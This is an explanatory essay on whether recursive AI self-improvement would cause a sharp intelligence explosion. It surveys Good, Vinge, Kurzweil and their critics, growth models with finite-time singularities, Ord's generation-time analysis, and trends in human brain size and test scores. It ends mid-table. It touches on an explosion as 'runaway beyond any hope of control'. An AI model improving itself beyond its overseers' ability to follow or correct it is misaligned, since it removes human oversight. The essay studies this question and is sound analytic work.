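# Hyperbolic Growth and the Case Against a Sharp Intelligence Explosion

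## The claim of runaway self-improvement and the argument against it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. Writers who expect an explosion, often called "the singularity", argue that a machine slightly better than people at designing machines would improve itself ever faster and soon far surpass human intelligence. Critics reply that people have used intelligence to improve their tools, teaching and institutions for thousands of years, with slow results. They argue that a slightly smarter machine, or a human-machine system in which people and computers work as one research unit, would not necessarily improve itself billions of times faster than people have.

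The dispute is about how quickly machine ability would rise. A gradual rise would give governments, companies and researchers years to notice problems and respond, while a sharp one might give them only weeks.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the claim its classic form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in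 the twentieth century.

Good's argument starts from a machine far better than the best human designer. An argument that starts from a machine only a little better than its makers needs an extra claim to show that later machines would get that far. The philosopher David Chalmers stated one in 2010, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems" (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). A machine ten per cent better than its designers could then build one roughly ten per cent better than itself, and so on.

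In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations faster still would break with the human past as sharply as people broke with the animals. He described the result as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and thought the post-human era might begin within a month or two of the first awakening, or within a day or two. He would be surprised, he wrote, if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

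Vinge listed computer networks, close links between people and computers, and improvements to human biology as alternatives to a machine working alone. He judged the partnership of people and computers much easier to achieve than pure AI. He also wrote that if engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, computers would stop improving at a very powerful level and no runaway would follow.

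Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made the human-machine route central and attached the best-known number to it. He set the singularity at 2045 and wrote that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today" (first edition, p. 136). He expected machines with access to their own design to improve themselves "in an increasingly rapid redesign cycle", until unenhanced people could no longer follow. The billion refers to the amount of computing capacity produced in a year, not the speed of that cycle, as the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* shows.

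### The runaway argument

None of the three writers set out every step, but a sharp explosion of the kind they describe rests on four premises.

1. A better designer builds a better designer. A machine that surpasses its makers at designing machines can build one that surpasses itself.
2. The gains do not shrink. Each new machine improves on the last by at least as large a proportion as before.
3. Each round takes less time. The generation time, which is the calendar time from one AI system to its improved successor, keeps falling.
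4. No other input holds the process back. Chips, electricity, data, experiments and human decisions either keep pace or turn out not to matter.

Good argued that better designers build better designers, an idea that is hard to reject outright. But in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) pointed out that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own ability at it. A program that learns to prove theorems does not thereby learn to write a better learning algorithm. Walsh added that, as of 2016, every improvement to deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had come from human effort. That is no longer true, because AI systems now write and speed up code for training other AI systems. The two abilities are still distinct, but the gap between them has narrowed.

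A machine that can always build a better one may still not get far. Walsh gives the case in which each generation improves by half as much as the one before. Such a system can improve itself for ever but will never more than double its original intelligence. This is why the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In their models, a machine may be able to design better machines without causing an explosion, because good ideas become harder to find or some scarce input limits the loop.

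The premise about time turns steady improvement into a runaway. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) includes a simple version of the reasoning. Two years after AIs reach human equivalence, their speed doubles. Since they now do their research twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would happen in a finite time. If every doubling took two years, growth would be exponential, which is still fast but has no date at which it runs away. Gains that shrink modestly each round can also add up to a runaway if the rounds shorten quickly enough, but gains that halve each time, as in Walsh's example, cannot, however short the rounds become.

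The recipe also assumes that no other input holds the research back, so that doubling the speed of thinking doubles the speed of everything the research needs. Hutter allows that engineering difficulties and other obstacles may stop the process well before any physical limit, with a less spectacular result than a singularity. In a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* consider shortages of data, computing power and experiments as possible obstacles, and do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

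### The counter-argument

The critics begin with humans, the one intelligent system whose record anyone can inspect. People have long used schools, books and laboratories to improve themselves, but their intelligence has grown slowly. Walsh cites the Flynn effect, the gradual rise in raw scores on intelligence tests over the last century, and remarks that raising one's own IQ is about as slow and painful today as it was a hundred years ago. He also says that people can get better at a particular task much more easily than they can get better at learning in general.

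A system slightly smarter than a person, or a person with a slightly better computer, faces nearly the same design problem with nearly the same ability, so the claim that the rate of improvement would rise hugely needs its own evidence. It isn't enough that the new system is smarter and can work on itself, because the same was true of each generation of people who learned from the last. The AI researcher François Chollet (2017), the writer Ted Chiang (2021), the economist Robin Hanson and the philosophers Magnus Vinding and David Thorstad have made arguments similar to Walsh's.

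An observation in Vinge's 1993 essay supports the argument against runaway self-improvement. He thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test of the time. If he was right, people working with computers have been smarter by that measure than any unaided person, and have been designing computers and software, for more than thirty years. Progress was fast, but for most of that time there was no sign of a runaway. However, an intelligence test is a narrow measure, and a 1993 workstation could not do research by itself.

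The step most open to attack is the claim that the machine begins in a similar position. People have improved almost everything around the brain but have barely changed the brain itself. They cannot copy a good researcher overnight, run her at ten times the speed, or edit her memory and test the result the same day. Software permits versions of all three. A defender of runaway self-improvement can therefore say that human history shows what happens when the designer stays nearly fixed, and that a designer able to redesign itself is a new case. The critic's best answer is to accept these differences, including the real advantages of copying and speed, and ask for measurements of how much faster each one makes the next improvement.

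The claim that the human record is slow is also open to dispute. Vinge opened his essay by calling the acceleration of technological progress the central feature of the twentieth century, and he took the same history as a reason to expect more acceleration. Test scores can rise slowly while technology advances rapidly. Which trend is the better guide depends on whether the question is about the ability of one mind or the output of a whole research community.

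Critics dispute only the claim that an intelligence explosion would be sharp. Walsh, for example, predicted in 2016 that AI would reach superhuman intelligence within thirty or forty years, but he rejected the idea that its growth would then run away. An AI system that outperformed every mathematician would therefore not count against the critics' case unless it also made later improvements to AI come much faster, and kept doing so.

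### Four meanings of "a billion times"

Phrases like Kurzweil's run together four quantities that can rise separately:

- level of ability, or which problems a system can solve at all, however long it takes;
- speed of thought, or how quickly it gets through the same reasoning;
- number of copies, or how many such systems work at once;
- rate of improvement, or how fast its ability is rising, for instance in per cent per year.

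Kurzweil's figure of a billion compares one total of computing capacity with another, so it is closest to a number of copies. Ability has no agreed unit. Walsh notes that exponential growth on one scale of intelligence is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so "a billion times more intelligent" means little until a scale is chosen. Vinge distinguished speed from ability. He called a human-like mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life.

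*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* quotes a passage in which Kurzweil combined all four. He imagined 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than scientists today and working 1,000 times faster, and concluded that an hour of their work would yield a century of progress. That is a speed-up of about 877,000 times, the number of hours in a century. A thousand scientists working 1,000 times faster do the work of a million ordinary ones, and the world already employs several million researchers. Nearly all of the claimed speed-up must therefore come from the scientists' greater intelligence, which is the only factor in the passage without a unit.

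Much faster thinking may do little to speed up AI improvement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory needs one month of thinking and three months of training on its chips to produce a model ten per cent better than the last. If a machine of the same ability that thinks a million times faster replaces the researchers, the month of thinking shrinks to under three seconds. The training run still takes three months, because the chips are no faster. Each round therefore takes about three months instead of four, so the laboratory improves its models about a third faster. Another millionfold increase in thinking speed would save less than three seconds per round.

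That calculation understates how much the fast thinker could gain. During a three-month training run, it would have about 250,000 years of subjective time to think, which it might use to plan smaller runs or learn more from each result. The gain would then exceed a third, perhaps by a wide margin, but its size would depend on how far thinking can replace experiments, which we can't infer from the millionfold increase in thinking speed. The rate of improvement would rise a millionfold only if every step of the round ran a million times faster, or if better ideas made up the difference.

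### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

When Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, popularised "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, he meant a program built to understand and rewrite itself. By 2026 people were using the phrase for almost any help that AI gives to AI research. The METR note sorts current uses by strength. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk use the term whenever models' capabilities help produce better models, however slightly. Others keep it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that needs no people.

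The most demanding definition of recursive self-improvement is an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. It comes from *When AI builds itself* (2026), which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the AI company Anthropic, and which states that "we are not there yet". By the loosest definition, Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement some time earlier. Its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, though people were still better at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust.

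Both senses can appear in a single news story. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used the term for AI that helps to speed up AI research, and Anthropic said it already saw signs of this. The same article reported Clark's forecast of a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. A reader could easily take the signs Anthropic reported as evidence that the forecast was already coming true. Clark later gave the two ideas separate names, which Cunningham's survey records. In the "maximalist" version, a system designs its own successor, and in the "prosaic" version, the productivity of AI laboratories compounds.

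Neither version settles how fast progress will be. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term for this reason and ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", which they define as AI being enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They treat this as separate from automation. A laboratory that had automated all its research could still advance at a steady pace if each improvement was harder to find than the last, while progress could speed up for years at a laboratory whose staff still chose every research direction.

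## Exponential, hyperbolic and other accelerating growth

How fast AI improves itself depends on how much more progress a better system makes than a worse one. Most writers who model the question put this relationship into one short equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the ability of an AI system on some numerical scale, and dA/dt is the rate at which A is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, sets how strongly ability affects the rate of progress. Doubling A multiplies that rate by 2^p, so it leaves the rate unchanged if p = 0, doubles it if p = 1 and quadruples it if p = 2.

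### One equation, three kinds of growth

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(p − 1), which people usually quote as a percentage per year. When p = 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. When p < 1, the rate falls as A rises. When p > 1, the rate rises with A and growth is hyperbolic.

Integrating the equation gives A at any date. With A = 1 at the start, the solution is

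A(t) = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p))

for every p except 1, where it is A(t) = e^(kt). If p is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and A rises as a power of time. If p is above 1, the term (1 − p) is negative, so the bracket shrinks and reaches zero at t = 1/[(p − 1)k]. At that date, called a finite-time singularity, the formula gives an infinite A. It marks a point by which the formula must have stopped describing the real system, not an event to expect in the world.

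Suppose k = 0.7 a year. The three cases below start with the same ability and the same growth rate, 70% a year, and differ only in p.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for A | (1 + 0.35t)² | e^(0.7t) | 1/(1 − 0.35t)² |
| A after 1 year | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| A after 2 years | 2.9 | 4.1 | 11 |
| First doubling | 14 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Thirtieth doubling | 27,000 years | 12 months | 19 minutes |
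| Time for a billion-fold rise | 90,000 years | 30 years | 2.86 years |

The three cases look almost the same after one year. They diverge over the roughly thirty doublings of a billion-fold rise because the doubling time changes. At p = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. At p = 1.5, each takes 0.71 times as long, so any number of doublings takes less than 2.86 years in total.

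All three columns contain a feedback loop. At p = 0.5, a system 100 times better than the first one improves ten times as fast in absolute terms, but its growth rate has fallen from 70% to 7% a year. The dispute over an intelligence explosion is therefore about the size of p, not whether a loop exists. Anthropic's report that Claude writes most of the company's code is evidence that p is above zero, but it doesn't establish whether p is above 1. Researchers try to estimate that from the returns on past research effort.

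The timing also depends on the constant k. If k were a hundred times smaller, the system with p = 1.5 would still have a singularity, but 286 years away. Small differences in the exponent also change the timing a great deal when p is close to 1. With k = 0.7, a billion-fold rise takes 99 years at p = 0.9 and about 12 years at p = 1.1.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff derived a hyperbola from two assumptions. The first was that the price of computing, which was then halving about every four years, fell at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the price would halve every two years. The second was that a fixed amount of money would be spent on artificial researchers each year. As computing got cheaper, this budget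 would buy more of them, and they would make computing cheaper still.

Once the research community is large, these two assumptions make its growth proportional to the square of its size, so p is in effect 2. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time to the singularity less than five times as long. If one year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has, the formula reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half.

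Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and he concluded only that the research community would grow at least 100-fold in 11 years.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) retells the model with Hutter's 2012 intervals, in which successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, adding up to four years. Doublings that each take half as long as the last correspond to p = 2.

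The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, began with an equally optimistic model and then weakened it. He related the world's technical knowledge to the speed of its computers, and first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies that speed. If people do all the research at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If computers do the research, speed grows hyperbolically, with p = 2.

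He thought the most realistic case was a mixture, in which people work at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. The curve for this mixture follows the old exponential until late, then turns upward. If speeds had been doubling every two years, his solution implies that about three years before the singularity, computers would be only 58% faster than the old trend predicted. A long record of smooth exponential progress therefore does not rule out hyperbolic growth.

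Moravec then called his first assumption "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching through a larger stock may take more computing. If computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential and there is no singularity, but there is still one if computing power rises with the square of knowledge.

Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any exponent above 1 is enough to produce a singularity. As the exponent approaches 1, the singularity moves further into the future but never disappears.

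Ord illustrates this refinement with successive generations of machines, whose speed need not double each time to produce a singularity. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the original time, and their total grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast, the rounds take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. With a first round of two years, infinitely many rounds would then fit into about 3.3 years.

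The models rest on strong assumptions:

- Solomonoff assumed that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, that machine researchers add to human ones without getting in each other's way, that the budget continues, and that new technologies keep cutting the price of computing. For technologies nobody had yet discovered, he conceded, there was only "a faith based on performance of the past".
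- Moravec assumed that research by machines needs only computing power, and that one rule converts knowledge into speed at every level. His weaker versions allow for diminishing returns, but not for a shortage of money, materials or experiments.
- Both men wrote equations in which improvement is continuous. A gain in speed contributes to the next gain at once, with no delay for designing, building or training a successor.

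### Growth faster than exponential, with no singularity

In his paper, published in August 2026, Ord asks how much of the usual result comes from the choice of a power law, kA^p. He replaces it with an arbitrary function f(A), which gives the rate of progress at each level of ability. The time a system needs for any small gain is the size of the gain divided by the rate of progress at that point. Adding up all these times, from the starting level to infinity, gives

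t* = ∫ dA/f(A).

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity at a finite date. If the total is infinite, it never does.

Outrunning every exponential is easier than reaching infinity in finite time, because it requires only that the proportional growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually rises above every fixed level. With power laws, where f(A) is proportional to A^p, both happen as soon as p exceeds 1, so a modeller who uses only power laws will never see one without the other.

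When A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, its proportional growth rate rises without limit, but too slowly for A to reach infinity in finite time. The result is double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Moravec found this case in 2003, with the function A(1 + log A). With the same start and k as the worked example, his version gives a billion-fold rise in 4.4 years, compared with 2.86 years at p = 1.5. After ten years A would have more than 470 digits but would still be finite.

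Ord suggests how such growth might arise. Suppose that A is the number of AI researchers, and that each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the number of colleagues they can learn from. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. He admits that the gap between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow in continuous models, and that growth could fall outside it if researchers duplicate each other's work or run short of easy ideas. The gap is much wider when improvement happens in separate rounds.

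### Growth in rounds

AI systems improve in steps. People or AI systems have to design, train and test each successor before its extra ability can help build the next one. Ord argues that earlier growth models neglected the time this takes, called the generation time.

Suppose first that every round takes the same time. Any finite period then contains finitely many rounds, each adding a finite amount, so A stays finite at every date and a singularity is impossible, however fast the gains grow. Similarly, the growth model in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), a paper from a different field, diverges at a finite date in its continuous version but not in its discrete version.

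The length of the rounds also affects the speed of growth. If the system in the worked example with p = 1.5 adds the same 0.7A^1.5 once a year instead of continuously, A grows from 1 to 1.7 after one year, 3.3 after two and 7.4 after three. It reaches 690 after six years, about 1.1 million after eight and 800 million after nine. It passes a billion in the tenth year, rather than in the third as it does with continuous growth.

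This system's doubling time falls from about 16 months in the first year to under a month in the tenth, and keeps falling towards zero. The doubling time depends on both how much each round adds and how long the round takes, so it can shrink forever even if every round takes a year. A falling doubling time is therefore good evidence of faster-than-exponential growth, but not of a singularity.

Ord then lets the generation time vary. His theorem is that A has a singularity if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

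- the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, even over infinitely many rounds, which Ord calls the Zeno condition after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes of motion;
- the gains add up without bound, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds, as with Walsh's machine, whose gains halve each time. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds happen before a fixed date and A passes every finite level.

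Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on have a finite sum and meet the Zeno condition, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not. The condition on the gains is much easier to satisfy. Adding one unit each round is enough, as is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. Larger gains cannot make up for rounds that stop getting shorter. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, points out that larger gains do not automatically shorten the next round either.

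However, the theorem is about whether A reaches infinity in finite time, and it implies little about how fast A grows. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes time proportional to 1/n, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. This produces no singularity, but if A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year, A rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with more than 600 digits in about two years.

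In his contrasting example, the generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth round adds only 1/n to A. This does produce a singularity, but if the first round took one year, the singularity would arrive after about a century, and A would gain less than 70 units in the first fifty years. Showing that no singularity can happen therefore doesn't show that progress will be slow.

### Ord's four phases

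Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already very short. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and organises its work, in seconds. But the scaffold accounts for only a small part of a system's research ability, and improvements to it would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Better methods of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, take months to develop, and a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten each of these loops by a large factor, but Ord expects each to hit some minimum.

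If the generation time has a floor, and each round raises A by a fixed proportion, he considers the following course quite plausible:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work, which brings the generation time down. The growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Fully automated research continues as a much steeper exponential.
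4. A approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens into an S-shape.

To illustrate the middle of this course with invented figures, suppose that the first round takes a year, each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, and every round raises A by half. If rounds could keep getting shorter without limit, infinitely many would fit into ten years, and A would follow a hyperbola with p of about 1.26. If no round can take less than a month, A follows the hyperbola for 24 rounds, or about nine years, and rises about 17,000-fold. Growth then becomes exponential, but A still rises about 130-fold every year.

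The growth equation has no ceiling. Even when p is negative, A grows slowly but without limit, so the modeller has to add a ceiling separately. Ord lists several possible ceilings. Silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, neural networks may fall far short of the best possible algorithms, and the available data may lack much of what a system would need to learn. An explosion could therefore happen and still stop well below the limits of intelligence.

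In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably would not cause an intelligence explosion, although he found one credible. His paper also warns that progress could be dangerously fast without an explosion. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old human pace.

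### What measurements can establish

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose a way for laboratories to estimate p. A laboratory would record the capability of its systems over time and plot the logarithm of the rate of improvement against the logarithm of capability. The slope of that line is an estimate of p.

They also prove that if the rate of improvement is always at least kA^p, with p above 1, then A reaches infinity no later than A(0)^(1 − p)/[k(p − 1)], where A(0) is the starting level. In the worked example, where p = 1.5, this limit is again 2.86 years. If p is 1 or less and k stays bounded, A never reaches infinity.

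The guarantee requires the inequality to hold at every level that A will ever reach, but a laboratory's records cover only the levels it has already passed. Progress that looks hyperbolic now may slow later, and progress that looks sluggish may speed up enough to compensate. Ord concludes that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the form of the curve is already known.

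He gives the example of a capability measure, A, that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, A eventually outgrows every exponential but never reaches a singularity. An analyst with a power law in mind would nonetheless take the first three figures as the start of a hyperbola.

Kendiukhov (2020) found in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* that past exponential growth is no better guide. In his model, people design AI until it matches them, then AI takes over as the engineer and the exponent in the growth equation changes from 1 to 2. In his example, AI starts at a hundredth of the human level and grows by about 59% a year. It takes ten years to match people and only 2.2 more to reach the singularity. The later exponent can't be inferred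 from the ten years of steady growth, because many different relationships between an engineer's ability and the rate of progress can fit the same record with a suitable choice of the constant k.

The switch need not be so abrupt. Kendiukhov allows that hyperbolic growth might begin before AI matches people, for instance because people and AI do better together than either does alone. The growth rate would then start to climb before the takeover, and observers could look for this.

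Ord would count a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also look at how the exponent is changing, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times. His negative result applies most strongly to the distant future. A laboratory can learn more about next year from last year's slope, if it can measure the slope well, because the curve has less time to change.

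Measuring it well is difficult. In the worked example, the three values of A after one year are 1.8, 2.0 and 2.4, so an error of a fifth in the capability score could make one case look like another. Yet A takes 90,000 years, 30 years and less than three years, respectively, to reach a billion.

### How the choice of scale changes the curve

An estimate of p also depends on the scale chosen for A. In chess, for example, players and programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to win about 64% of the time. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) reported that the ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for over thirty years since the 1980s, while computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially. The post called Elo the natural measure of chess skill and used the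 straight line to question the idea of an intelligence explosion.

Ord's analysis weakens that argument. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of winning. A lead of 100 points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, and 400 points means 10 to 1. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. Its progress can correctly be described as linear in Elo or exponential in odds.

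The same problem affects any attempt to estimate p from a graph. Suppose ten points are added to every score in the exponential case of the worked example, so that the system starts at 11 instead of 1. The system itself hasn't changed, but the measured exponent now starts at 11 and falls gradually towards 1. Jafari and colleagues address this by fixing a standard unit and a standard zero point, but the choice of zero is still a convention, and the estimate depends on it.

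Taking the logarithm of a quantity can change whether its growth is faster than exponential, but it does not remove a singularity. If the quantity goes to infinity at a certain date, its logarithm does so at the same date. In the worked example with p = 1.5, the logarithm of A rises much more slowly than A, but both are infinite at 2.86 years.

This holds only if neither measure can go to infinity without the other. Ord gives reliability and the average time between failures as a pair that fails this test. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails about once in a hundred tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right fails about once in a thousand. As reliability approaches 100%, the time between failures goes to infinity. A graph of the time between failures would therefore have a singularity on the day reliability reached 100%. No law of physics forbids that, and it would not require unlimited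 intelligence.

Ord applies the point to METR's time horizon, a widely used measure based on how long people take to do the tasks an AI system can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would do tasks of the kind in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still learn less efficiently than a person or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems. Ord also doubts that longer time horizons would rapidly shorten the generation time, because they reflect how long a system can keep working rather than how fast it works.

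### Why an infinity need not discredit a model

A hyperbola might fit the growth of AI over many orders of magnitude before it fails, even though infinite ability is impossible on most measures. An exponential likewise describes the early growth of a population well, though no population grows for ever. The modellers do not expect infinite ability either. Solomonoff remarked in 1985 that "infinity is a bit high", and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes A will literally become infinite.

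Kendiukhov defends his model on similar grounds and quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard singularities as idealisations that point to a coming change of regime. World population is a precedent. It had been following a hyperbola, but in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette put the peak of its growth rate in 1970, about 80 years before the date when that hyperbola would have reached infinity.

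The size of the rise depends on when growth stops following the hyperbola. In the worked example with p = 1.5, A passes 100 about three and a half months before the singular date, 10,000 about ten days before, a million about one day before, and a billion 48 minutes before. If the formula failed ten days early, it would still have correctly predicted a 10,000-fold rise in under three years. But the remaining 100,000-fold rise to a billion would have to come in those last ten days, with rounds of improvement that took hours and then minutes.

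A minimum generation time removes that last stretch. Suppose no round can take less than a month or do more than double A. Growth then stops following the hyperbola when A reaches about 100, after roughly two and a half years, because beyond that point the hyperbola would require A to double in less than a month. If A kept doubling every month, it would pass a billion about two years later.

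## What the slow growth of human intelligence shows

Critics of a sharp intelligence explosion cite people's slow success at improving themselves over thousands of years as evidence against such an explosion in machines. But the human record combines several trends that moved at different speeds. Over the past ten thousand years, brains did not grow and may have shrunk, while people went from stone tools to spacecraft. Scores on intelligence tests, which have existed for only about a century, rose quickly and then began to fall in some countries.

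### Brain size

*Australopithecus*, a group of upright-walking apes that lived about three million years ago, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a living great ape's. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 1,350 to 1,500 cubic centimetres for modern humans and Neanderthals. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) merged fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossil skulls. On average, brain volume in the line leading to modern humans grew by about 52% every million years, doubling about every 1.7 million years.

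Brain size grew in bursts, according to Gingerich's analysis. It barely changed between 3.2 and 2 million years ago, grew for half a million years, barely changed again until about 700,000 years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found a smoother pattern, in which brains grew gradually within each species and grew faster in later species than in earlier ones. They corrected for body mass, separated change within species from differences between species, and repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree to allow for uncertain dates and relationships. They note that a feedback could produce the acceleration, with larger brains favouring richer culture, technology or language, and these in turn favouring larger brains.

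Human brains did not keep growing into recent times. In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues reported that they had shrunk, mostly in the last 3,000 years, perhaps because people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by others. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) objected that 578 of the study's 987 skulls came from the last hundred years and only 23 from the critical period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. When they averaged the skulls by century, the decline disappeared, and they concluded that brain size had been stable for 300,000 years.

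DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that this method gives a century with one skull as much weight as a century with hundreds. In their revised data, 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the end of the last ice age average 1,458 cubic centimetres, compared with their estimate of about 1,328 for today's worldwide average. The two sides disagree about whether brains shrank, but neither finds that they grew.

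Brain volume is a rough guide to ability. *Human brains have shrunk* puts Albert Einstein's brain at about 1,291 cubic centimetres, slightly below the modern average.

### Ancient DNA

Genes could have changed the brain without making it larger. In April 2026 a team led by Ali Akbari and David Reich at Harvard published *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, a study of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and western Asia. They found many hundreds of genetic variants that strong natural selection had made steadily more or less common over the last ten thousand years. Combinations of variants that predict better cognitive performance in people today became more common. For several traits, such combinations shifted by about one standard deviation.

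Researchers build a genetic score of this kind by adding up many variants, each weighted by how strongly it correlates with test results or schooling in living people. They cannot check the score against the abilities of people who lived in the Bronze Age. Akbari and Reich's team caution that the effects were estimated in industrialised societies and that it is unclear how they relate to what helped people survive in the past. An earlier study of ancient Europeans, *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans*, warns that genetic research on intelligence partly measures performance in Western schooling.

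Another analysis, *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, covered 3,244 ancient people from the same region. A genetic score for general cognition rose over nearly 20,000 years, but a score linked to language did not change. Anthropology.net's *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) criticises writers who use genetic scores and ancient DNA to support claims about race. It argues that the evidence counts against those claims by the standards of the geneticists who built these tools.

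Suppose, for illustration, that a score accounts for a tenth of the variation in test results. A rise of one standard deviation in the score over ten thousand years would then predict a rise of about a third of a standard deviation in the results, or about five IQ points. Even if the whole shift carried over to ability, the gain would be only 15 points over the same period.

### Test scores

Test scores rose far faster. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, pooled results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found an average rise of about 2.8 IQ points a decade between 1909 and 2013. The gains had shrunk in recent decades.

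In some countries the trend has reversed. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, studied Norwegian men who took a test for military service. Scores rose among those born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. The same rise and fall appeared among brothers, so changes in which families had children cannot explain it. Schooling, health and other living conditions are more likely causes.

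| Measure | Period | Average time for a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 3.2 million years ago to 10,000 years ago | 240,000 years |
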